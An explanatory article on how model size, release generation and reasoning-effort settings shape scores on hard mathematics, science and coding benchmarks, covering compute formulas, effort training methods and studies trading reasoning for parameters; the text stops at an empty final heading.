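# Reasoning Effort, Model Generation and Model Size on Hard Technical Tasks

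## Three things that determine a model's score: size, generation and reasoning effort

Developers test large language models, which are neural networks that continue text, on hard questions in mathematics, physics and programming, and leaderboards rank the results. A model's rank depends largely on its size (how many learned numbers it contains), its generation (which release it belongs to) and its reasoning effort (how much reasoning it writes out before it answers). Someone comparing two scores usually wants to know the effect of one of these factors, but the scores combine all three.

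### How a model comes to answer a question

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. To produce one token, a computer runs the text so far through the network, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Parameters are the numbers the network uses to calculate these probabilities, and training sets their values.

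In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more likely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pretraining gives a model fluency and many facts, but not much skill at long problems.

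Most of that skill comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts problems in mathematics or code, a program checks each result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and training makes the successful attempts likelier. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes how DeepSeek did this for its R1 model in January 2025. The rewards covered only the final answer and its formatting, never the quality of the steps in between, and the model still learned to work through a problem in writing, backtrack and correct itself. That written work is the reasoning trace, and its units are reasoning tokens. (Raschka warns against taking "reasoning" literally, as a claim that the model thinks the way people do.)

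Writing before answering helps because it gives a model more computation. A model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, so one that must answer at once gets only a few passes through the network. If it writes 10,000 tokens first, it gets 10,000 more passes, and each one can use the partial results already written.

### Size, generation and effort

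Size is the number of parameters, but describing many large models now takes two numbers, the total and the number used per token. These are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The total limits how much a model can store, and the number used determines most of the compute per token.

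A generation is one release in a developer's series of models, and it combines several changes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the successor to V4-Flash. The new model kept the "Flash" name, but it grew from 284 to 552 billion total parameters, and its pretraining text grew from 32 to 45 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also redesigned the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones) and built new training tasks. So some of the difference in scores between two generations can come from size.

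Effort is a setting that changes how much a model reasons without changing its parameters. On V4.1-Flash, it is a number from 1 to 100 in the instructions before the question. The model is trained to adjust the length of its reasoning to that number.

### A leaderboard entry is a configuration

DeepSeek tested both V4 models at three effort levels. These are the percentages correct on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert-level questions, without tools:

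| Model | No reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (13 billion active) | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49 billion active) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |

DeepSeek-V4 has six scores on this test, ranging from 7.7 to 37.7 depending on model size and reasoning effort. Moving from Flash to Pro at the same effort changes the score by about 5 points at most, while moving from no reasoning to Max adds 27 points for Flash and 30 for Pro. Flash at Max scores about the same as Pro at High.

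Even this table does not isolate effort perfectly. DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens of context without reasoning, 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max, and on mathematical questions it gave Pro at Max a prompt asking for a rigorous proof. A score therefore applies to a configuration, which means a specific model together with its effort setting, token budget (the most tokens the test lets it use), tools and, strictly speaking, prompt. The software that supplies the tools and collects the answers is called the harness.

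Commercial model families offer similar choices, but with less published information. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, in falling order of capability. Astra and Sol each have five effort levels, from low to max, and Terra adds a sixth, none. That makes sixteen combinations without Luna, and the guide gives no parameter counts for any of the models. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave both the same drawing prompt. Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max. Sol's cost 2.41 and 13.69 cents, so the cheaper model at max cost more than the expensive one at high. These figures come from a single prompt, and the exact ratios will differ for others.

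Names and labels are an unreliable guide to a model's size, generation and reasoning effort. *AMTFV* (2026), a paper on self-correction in mathematics, lists GPT-5.4-Mini and GPT-5.4-Mini-Think as separate entries, though they are the same OpenAI model run with reasoning effort set to "none" and "low". The label "high" means effort 75 on DeepSeek's own service but 50 in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide.

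The model behind a service can also change without a change of name. This happened with DeepSeek's V4-Flash during the experiments for *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026). When the researchers reran 20 earlier prompts at the same settings, the reasoning traces were four to five times shorter on every problem. They left out the remaining DeepSeek runs because those would have compared two different models.

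### What one answer costs to compute

A simple formula puts size and effort on a common scale. The computation for one answer is approximately

C = 2 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters, T is the number of tokens the model generates, and C counts arithmetic operations. The 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token.

A model with 20 billion active parameters that writes 40,000 tokens performs 2 × 20 billion × 40,000, or 1.6 quadrillion, operations. A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 4,000 tokens performs the same number. The formula doesn't measure whether the two answers are equally good.

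T depends as much on the question as on the effort setting. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition, V4.1-Flash averaged 4,600 tokens per answer at effort 25 and 11,400 at effort 100. On MathArena Apex, a much harder set of competition problems, it averaged 29,100 and 86,100 tokens at the same two settings. The model activates 16 billion parameters when it writes, so by the formula it used between about 0.15 and 2.8 quadrillion operations per answer.

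The formula leaves out the computation needed to read the input. This is minor for a competition problem, which is a paragraph long, but substantial when a model reads a large code base. V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading, so 100,000 tokens of input add 1.6 quadrillion operations, over four times what the model uses to write a typical AIME answer at full effort.

The formula 2 × N × T also leaves out the part of attention that takes more computation as the text gets longer, because in the standard design each new token draws on every earlier one. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token of the older DeepSeek-V3.2, although it has more active parameters, so a count based on N alone would rank the two in the wrong order. Newer designs reduce this growth. For V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context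 raises the computation per token by only a quarter. For short questions with answers of some tens of thousands of tokens, 2 × N × T is a decent first estimate.

API prices depend on what the provider chooses to charge as well as on the computation, so a ranking by price may not match a ranking by C.

### Longer reasoning, parallel attempts, tools

Inference compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used in training. Higher effort settings increase it by making a single line of reasoning longer, which raises T.

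Another way is to run the same question several times in parallel and combine the results. With k attempts of similar length, the total is k times C. The usual method is a majority vote on the final answer, which works when correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong ones reach different answers. It fails when most attempts make the same mistake. Parallel attempts need more hardware but add little waiting time.

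A model can also work for longer by using tools. It writes code, a program runs it, and the model continues with the output added to its text. On the research-mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page sets a limit of one million tokens per problem, counting both input and output, and requires the model to submit an answer once it passes 660,000. DeepSeek allowed its V4 models up to 500 tool calls per problem when it tested them on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Some of the work happens outside the model, in a Python process that 2 × N × T does not count.

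All of these can happen at once. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to hand parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, each doing its own reasoning. A score from such a system can reflect far more computation than the effort label indicates.

### The main benchmarks

Five tests come up constantly in comparisons of reasoning models:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong US high-school students with fifteen questions, each answered by a whole number from 0 to 999. It no longer separates the best models: V4.1-Flash at full effort got every question of the 2026 edition right.
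- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at graduate level, written so that a web search does not settle them. With four options per question, guessing earns 25%.
- FrontierMath has 338 original problems, of which a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The 43 hardest form Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after addressing errors in 42% of the problems, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones.
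- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic fields, with short, checkable answers. It mixes recall of obscure facts with reasoning.
- CritPt poses physics problems of the kind a supervisor might give a junior researcher, as *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) puts it. Epoch AI counts 71 unpublished challenges, split into roughly 190 smaller tasks, with answers that a program can check.

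Test sets also change while keeping the same name. Artificial Analysis runs widely cited model rankings, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies a 1,000-question version of HLE, half reasoning and half knowledge, and a 40-problem hard subset of a revised CritPt.

### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score on these tests is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. Because models choose tokens partly at random, a second run can give a different score, so testers often repeat the test and average the results. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs CritPt five times.

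pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It can only be equal to pass@1 or higher, and the gap depends on how a model fails. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 20%. One has a one-in-five chance on every question. Over eight independent attempts it solves each question with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, so its pass@8 is about 83%. The other always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@8 is still 20%.

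To achieve a model's pass@k score in practice, a user has to know which of the k attempts was right. DeepSeek reports pass@8 for V4 on 200 university-level competition problems in Lean, where the proof checker identifies a valid proof automatically, so a user could achieve that score. For an ordinary question with an unknown answer, pass@8 is an upper limit that a majority vote will usually fall short of. Comparing one model's pass@8 with another's pass@1 is a mistake.

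### Which factor did it?

On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, NVIDIA lists 61.8 for the preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 72.1 for the preview of the much larger V4-Pro. The gap between the previews looks like an effect of size. A later release of Flash, dated 31 July, scores 82.7. Generation is the obvious explanation for that gain, but it may not be the only one. If the new release also writes more tokens per task, part of the gain comes from inference compute.

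In another case, Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind a DeepSeek V4 Pro release with 1.7 trillion parameters running at max effort. The DeepSeek release has 63 times as many total parameters, but the compute needed per token depends on active parameters. It has less than twice as many of those if the Qwen model uses all of its parameters and the DeepSeek release still activates 49 billion, as the preview did. The scores also don't measure how many tokens each model wrote.

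A comparison can show whether size, generation or effort explains a difference in score only if it changes one of them and holds the other two fixed. Generation is the hardest to isolate because a new release changes so much at once. Effort is the easiest, since anyone with access to a model can run the same parameters again at a different effort setting.

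## How a reasoning effort setting works

An effort setting changes the text that a model receives before the question. For example, the system message (the instructions that come before the user's question) for OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b includes the line "Reasoning: low", "Reasoning: medium" or "Reasoning: high". Each new token depends on all the text before it, so this line can affect everything the model generates, including the marker that ends the reasoning.

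The line only works if training has connected it to a certain amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4's Max mode uses an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted", and Raschka notes that the same words would not have the same effect in another model's prompt. Developers make the connection by fine-tuning the model on labelled examples, by changing the reward in reinforcement learning, or both. OpenAI has not published how it trained the levels of gpt-oss or its commercial models, but Raschka suspects it used both methods.

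### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To teach effort levels, a developer puts an effort label in each prompt and pairs the prompt with a response that contains the desired amount of reasoning. People can write these responses, or another model can generate them for the developer to filter. After training on enough examples, the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the label, much as it writes a short text when asked for a summary.

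Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, has the simplest version, an on/off switch. Its developers first train the model to reason, then fine-tune it on a mixture of examples, some with a full reasoning trace and others with an empty trace followed by a short answer. To switch reasoning off, the software writes the empty trace at the start of the model's response. The model then continues with the answer, because that is what followed an empty trace in its training examples.

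The examples can also come from another company's model. NVIDIA created the medium-effort mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra by fine-tuning on traces that gpt-oss-120b generated at its own medium setting, so the mode initially imitated how long that model reasons. NVIDIA then adjusted the mode with reinforcement learning, in which about 2.5% of the prompts were set to medium effort.

### A price on each token

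The plain reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer ignores length. A developer can teach effort levels by subtracting a cost for every token:

reward = accuracy − λ(e) × tokens

Here e is the effort level stated in the prompt, and λ(e) is the penalty per token at that level, which falls as effort rises. The formula is a reconstruction. Raschka infers a reward of this kind for Inkling, an open model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The company disclosed that it put the desired effort in the system message and adjusted the penalty per token to match, but it did not publish the exact reward or the penalty values.

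Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gets 60% of a certain kind of problem right with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% right with 20,000. If the penalty at low effort is 0.00002 per token, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56 for short reasoning and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for long reasoning, so training favours short reasoning. If the penalty at high effort is a tenth as large, the averages are 0.596 and 0.76, so training favours long reasoning. The same parameters learn both behaviours because the prompt always indicates which penalty applies.

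More generally, writing another 1,000 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty for those tokens, which in this example is 2 percentage points at low effort and 0.2 at high effort. On an easy problem, extra reasoning stops being worthwhile early at either setting. This is consistent with the behaviour of V4.1-Flash, which at full effort writes far more on MathArena Apex than on AIME. λ sets the penalty for length rather than the length itself, so if two developers chose the same λ, their models would still write different amounts, because accuracy improves with length at a different rate in each model.

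Inkling's effort scale is continuous, from 0 to 1, so a prompt can specify an effort of 0.8. Most of Inkling's post-training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also lists seven named effort levels for the model, from "none" to "max".

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has published a more specific rule for its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot first estimates a token limit for each training problem. On simple checkable tasks, a correct answer within the limit earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but any answer that exceeds the limit earns −1, even if it is correct. Lower limits produce the lower effort levels.

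Moonshot found that training with a fixed limit on length can make a model so used to short solutions that it no longer benefits from reasoning longer. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, it developed a method called Toggle, which alternates between training with a limit and training without one, and applies the limit to a problem only once the model solves that problem often enough. In a test on the related K2 Thinking model, Toggle cut the number of tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores. Toggle shortens the model's ordinary reasoning without adding an effort setting for the user, so token use can fall by a quarter with no change of label.

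### Merging separately trained modes

DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for V4's no-reasoning, High and Max modes, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Each mode had its own context window and length penalty, with a larger window and a milder penalty for Max than for High.

DeepSeek then merged the specialists by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model (the student) generates a response, a specialist (the teacher) computes its own probabilities for each token of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns to imitate different specialists under different instructions, with a single set of parameters. DeepSeek's report does not give the exact penalties or explain how teachers were assigned in enough detail to reproduce the assignment.

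Moonshot used the same approach for Kimi K3 on a larger scale. It trained a low-effort, a high-effort and a max-effort specialist for each of three areas (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and distilled all nine into one model.

In these recipes, the difference between two effort levels depends on many choices about penalties, limits and context windows, so the step from High to Max on V4 does not correspond to a fixed amount of extra reasoning.

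### A learned habit and an external cut-off

With all of these methods, the model ends its own reasoning by producing the closing marker. Software can also end the reasoning by counting the reasoning tokens, inserting the closing marker when the count reaches a limit, and letting the model answer from what it has written so far.

Qwen3 can continue from a reasoning trace cut off in this way, although its developers never trained it to. They report that the ability appeared after the fine-tuning that created the on/off switch. NVIDIA explicitly trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer from unfinished reasoning by fine-tuning it on traces cut at random points and joined to their original final answers. NVIDIA excluded the inserted closing marker from the training signal, so this data did not teach the model to stop at random points. A Nemotron user can combine either reasoning mode with an external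 limit.

The learned effort levels in gpt-oss don't specify a length, so the model can still produce a long trace on a hard question at low effort. A cut-off sets a maximum length, but it may interrupt the model before it has an answer. Most benchmarks impose some kind of limit, so a score at high effort can depend on both the effort level and the limit.

*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested writing the limit into the prompt. The prompt gave Qwen3-14B a maximum number of reasoning tokens and asked for a suitable strategy. This shortened typical traces by 12 to 17%, almost regardless of the maximum stated. Raising the maximum from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. With a maximum of 512, the model stayed within the limit on 1.9% of its GPQA Diamond runs.

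On GPQA Diamond, a simple classifier was 94% accurate at identifying which of four limits the prompt contained, using the model's activations (the intermediate values inside the network) at the end of the prompt. Once the reasoning began, the classifier's accuracy mostly fell to chance. Without training that rewards keeping to a limit, a model can encode the limit but hardly act on it.

### Stopping sooner or reasoning better

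A model at low effort gives a shorter answer. It might get further with each token, or it might reason in much the same way and stop earlier. The usual plot of final score against final length can't show which is happening. Carlon and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing runs on the same question after the same number of tokens.

They ran the two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options that covers many subjects. Each model answered every question three times at each effort level. If a low-effort run finished after 400 tokens, for example, the researchers cut the matching high-effort run at 400 tokens, closed its reasoning, and recorded which option the model then gave the highest probability. On finished runs, this method matched the model's own answer at least 98% of the time.

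The lower-effort answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons (two models, two tests, and low or medium effort versus high), by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 65.0% at low effort and 41.4% at high effort when the high-effort runs were cut off at the same length.

That gap doesn't show that low effort reasons better, because the comparison was made at the point where the low-effort run finished, when the high-effort run was usually still working. So the researchers also stopped every run at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by which run had finished. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b at low effort was 19.0 points ahead of high effort at this point. In 74% of pairs, only the low-effort run had finished, and these pairs contributed 15.8 of the 19.0 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed the other 3.2.

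Across the eight comparisons, pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within those pairs was statistically significant. Low effort's early advantage comes mostly from committing to an answer sooner. After the same number of tokens, unfinished reasoning is about equally useful at either setting, as far as this experiment can detect.

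The reasoning text itself does differ between effort levels. A classifier that saw only the first 64 tokens of gpt-oss reasoning identified the effort level (low, medium or high) with 70% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. In gpt-oss-20b, lower-effort traces began with more digits and mathematical operators and mentioned fewer alternative approaches. Finished lower-effort runs were also more often confidently wrong. The model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21 to 36% of them, depending on the comparison, against 0.2 to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

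The researchers repeated the test on Omni-MATH-2, a set of mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. These are the percentages correct for gpt-oss-120b on 490 problems when every run has to answer by a given point:

| Cut-off (reasoning tokens) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 | 39.6 | 30.6 |
| 2,048 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 41.0 |
| 4,096 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 52.7 |

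Low effort is the most accurate setting at cut-offs up to 2,048 tokens, but medium overtakes it by 4,096. High effort is the least accurate at every cut-off. Without a cut-off, low effort reached 61.2% and medium 70.6%, so low gained almost nothing after 4,096 tokens while medium was still improving. High effort can be the most accurate when it has enough tokens to finish, but an evaluation with a limit of 4,096 tokens would rank it last. Each setting was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

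A control can sometimes improve the reasoning as well as shorten it. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens rose from 59.7 to 63.5%. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run had finished, which earlier stopping cannot explain. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was 1.0 point and no longer clearly different from zero.

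The study covers two older model families and mostly multiple-choice questions. The same split between stopping and reasoning may not hold for the newest commercial models, which only their developers can cut off and inspect in this way.

### "High" is not a unit

These recipes don't tie a label to a fixed number of tokens. The number depends on the example lengths, token penalties and limits the developer chooses, and on the model's abilities. Numerical settings have the same problem. For example, 0.8 on Inkling and 80 on V4.1-Flash are positions on unrelated scales. One label can even mean different things for a single model, as the two values behind "high" on V4.1-Flash showed.

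The same effort label can produce different amounts of reasoning within one model family. Carlon and colleagues found that, at medium effort, gpt-oss-20b finished its reasoning within 512 tokens on 16% of GPQA Diamond runs, and gpt-oss-120b on 29%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 52% and 75%. The larger model tends to stop sooner under the same label, so comparing the two at "medium" changes the amount of reasoning as well as the model size.

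The differences can be larger between developers. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) tested six models in February 2026 at 21 combinations of model and effort, with 600 trials for each combination. The models had to settle a dispute over one word. For instance, a draft says that a patient should return to the "previous" dose if a new dose causes problems, a reviewer objects to the dose the draft names, and the model has to judge whether the reviewer is right. The score is balanced accuracy, on which a model that ignored the content would get about 0.5.

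Ekekezie warns that levels with the same name are not comparable across models, and the token counts support this. At "low", Google's service reported no reasoning tokens for Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.2 used some. GPT-5.2 scored highest at xhigh, where it used 4.6 million reasoning tokens, or about 7,700 per trial. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at medium, where it used 660,000, or 1,100 per trial, about one-seventh as many.

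The choice of label changes the ranking as well:

| Model | Score at low | Score at high | Best score (level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.590 | 0.700 | 0.942 (xhigh) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.675 | 0.903 | 0.903 (high) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.849 | 0.884 | 0.894 (medium) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.965 (low) |

If all four models run at "high", GPT-5.2 comes last, behind its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini. If each runs at its best level, GPT-5.2 comes second. Gemini 3 Pro at low effort scored slightly above GPT-5.2 at xhigh for about 5% of the cost per trial. All of this rests on ten scenarios about a single word, so the ranking says little about the models in general, and the small drops at higher effort in the table are not statistically significant. What the table does show is that matching labels can reverse an order. (It leaves out Anthropic's models: Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write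 the test material, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran only with reasoning on or off.)

Using default settings doesn't make a comparison even either, because the defaults can be at different positions on the developers' scales. The default for gpt-oss is medium, the middle of its three levels, while the default for Kimi K3 in Moonshot's coding tool is max, the highest of its three.

The ratio between two models' token use depends on the task, so measuring it once is not enough to convert between their effort labels. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) counted the tokens that models wrote per move in two simple games.

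In the paper's tests on Nim, a game where players take objects from heaps and a short calculation gives the perfect move, Gemini 3.1 Pro played optimally using about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.4. The two models used similar amounts in tic-tac-toe, so a token conversion rate between them measured on one game would have been wrong by about a factor of three on the other.

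## When more reasoning can replace a larger model

Effort labels mean different things in different models, so a test of whether reasoning can replace size has to compare amounts of computation instead. By the formula C = 2 × N × T, a model with a fourteenth of the active parameters can write 14 times as many tokens for the same computation per answer. The extra tokens can generally make up for the missing parameters if the small model already solves that kind of problem some of the time, but are almost no help otherwise.

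### Search and revision on school mathematics

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in an experiment that later researchers still dispute. They ran PaLM 2-S*, a Google model older than today's reasoning models, on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it.

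PaLM 2-S* could not reliably check or correct its own work, so the researchers fine-tuned models for each job. One, a verifier, scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. To produce its training data, the researchers had PaLM 2-S* repeatedly complete the solution from each step and recorded how often the final answer was correct.

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete solutions and software picks the answer with the highest score. Beam search uses the verifier earlier, to score each step. With 16 beams and a width of 4, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps, the software keeps the 4 highest-scoring ones, and the model writes 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again. The process repeats until the solutions are complete.

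Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones (the largest was 256 solutions). The verifier makes mistakes, and a thorough search finds solutions that it wrongly scores highly. Some of these ended in repetitive filler, and others had only one or two steps. On easy questions, a larger beam search budget lowered accuracy.

Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to revise its own answers, training it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy kept rising beyond the fourth revision, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used the verifier or a majority vote to choose from the whole chain of answers. Reasoning models such as R1 now make this kind of correction within a single trace.

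No method was best on every question. The researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model was right. Accuracy on the easy groups was highest when all the computation went into successive revisions, and on the hard groups when some of it went into new answers written from scratch. Choosing the best method for each group gave about the same accuracy as best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to sample the 2,048 answers, which is eight times the largest search budget, so a real system would need a way to judge difficulty with much less computation.

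Snell and colleagues also compared the small model, using the best method for each group of questions, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The small model generally did better on the easier questions and the large one on the hardest. In between, the result depended on how much computation they allowed the small model, which depended on how they counted the computation used in training.

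### The exchange rate between size and tokens

Let N be the number of parameters in the small model, P the number of tokens in its pretraining, and G the number of tokens that a model would generate over its lifetime if it answered each question once. Generating text takes about 2 × N operations per token. Training takes about 6 × N, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. The small model's lifetime total is therefore

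6NP + 2NG

A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same text, costs M times as much on both counts. If the small model may use the same total, its generation can grow by a factor k:

6NP + k × 2NG = M × (6NP + 2NG)

Subtracting 6NP from both sides and dividing by 2NG gives

k = M + 3(M − 1) × P/G

The first term, M, comes from the lower cost of running the small model. The second is the computation saved in training, converted into generated tokens. (If the model uses its extra tokens for repeated attempts of equal length, k is also the number of attempts.)

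With M = 14 and equal token totals, P/G is 1 and k = 14 + 3 × 13 = 53. If training costs nothing, the second term disappears and k = 14. Snell and colleagues tested three ratios of generated to pretraining tokens, which give these values:

| Generated tokens ÷ pretraining tokens | k for a model 14 times smaller |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 1 (equal totals) | 53 |
| 22 | 16 |
| Training cost ignored | 14 |

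The full formula applies to a developer who has not yet trained either model, because choosing the smaller one saves the extra cost of training the larger one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. At 40,000 tokens per answer, a model would generate that many tokens after 800 million answers. A laboratory that wants a model for a limited set of research problems may never get near that number, so its k could be in the hundreds. For a company with a heavily used product, k falls towards 14.

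Someone choosing between two existing models should use k = 14, because the training cost has already been spent. A customer who pays per token should replace M with the ratio of the two models' per-token prices.

The small model did best when k was large, as it is for a developer who expects to generate little text. At a k of about 16, the case closest to an ordinary user's, it kept its advantage only on the easier questions. The study does show that a small model can beat one 14 times larger, but much of the support for that claim comes from crediting the small model with training compute that a user can't use.

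The comparison also favored the small model because the large model got no search, revision or second attempt. A user who has both could use extra computation on the large one too.

### Why the hardest questions favoured the larger model

As with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 20%, 14 attempts raise the chance to 96%. If p is 0.1%, 14 attempts raise it to only 1.4%, and 258 attempts to 23%. The verifier also has to find the one correct solution among more than 200 wrong ones, and the verifier in this experiment performed worst when searching that many candidates.

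If a larger model solves the same question 10% of the time, the small model at 0.1% needs about 105 attempts and a perfect verifier to match one attempt by the larger model. That is about twice the 53 attempts it gets with equal token totals, and over seven times the 14 that a user gets. If the small model's chance of success is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

The formula is only a guide, because real attempts are not independent and a revision can improve on the attempt before it. But in the hardest of the five groups, none of the search methods made much progress, and revision also brought only small gains on hard problems. Extra parameters can raise p itself, and they also help with questions that depend on stored facts, which reasoning can't supply.

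### Two comparisons that favoured size

In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Boizard and colleagues tested whether small models benefit more from using a fixed amount of computation for reasoning or for more parameters with ordinary short answers. They had a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off, which produced one set of training examples with reasoning traces and one without. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on each set.

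At equal size, the reasoning versions usually scored higher. On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model got 55.4%, slightly above the 53.6% of the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, which is about 4.7 times as large. By the formula 2 × N × T, the small model therefore uses less compute only if it writes less than 4.7 times as many tokens as the large one. Reasoning models in this study wrote about 7 times as many tokens as ordinary models on open-ended tasks, and 10 to 15 times as many on multiple-choice tasks.

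Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal compute instead of equal size, and the ordinary models were more accurate in most cases. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model needed ten times the inference compute of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model to reach similar accuracy. On general multiple-choice questions, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy with a fifth of the fine-tuning compute.

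The exception was open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above, where reasoning models were among the best options for their inference compute. The paper is inconsistent about training compute, stating in one passage that no reasoning model matches an ordinary model at equal training compute and in another that reasoning models do so from 7 billion parameters upward. Models can also be trained only partly on reasoning traces. When these traces made up 25 to 50% of a shuffled training set, the models improved at mathematics while still writing short answers.

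All of these models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned reasoning by imitating a teacher model, so the result may not carry over to large models trained by reinforcement learning. The disadvantage of reasoning in training compute also shrank as the models in the paper grew, which suggests it may be smaller in larger models.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested extra computation outside the reasoning trace. They ran Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using four methods:

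- Self-consistency is a majority vote over several answers.
- In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer.
- In debate, several copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own.
- In a mixture of agents, several copies propose answers, further layers combine them, and a last copy writes the final answer.

The 70-billion-parameter (70B) model scored 64.3% when it reasoned step by step and answered once. No 8B setup reached 53%, even though the largest ones used more computation than the 70B model's single answer. With the same computation budget, the best 8B setup was about 13% less accurate. The sampling error is around plus or minus 3 points, too small to explain this gap.

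Extra computation worked better on the large model. The mixture of agents raised its score from 64.3% to 71.4% but used about 20 times as much computation as a single answer, while a majority vote reached 68.7%. Self-refinement scored lower than a single answer despite using more computation.

Two limitations of the study probably favour the larger model. The study tested both models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may have damaged the smaller one more, and neither was a reasoning model. A modern 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason would likely do better, though it isn't clear by how much at a matched budget.

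### Why the answers differ

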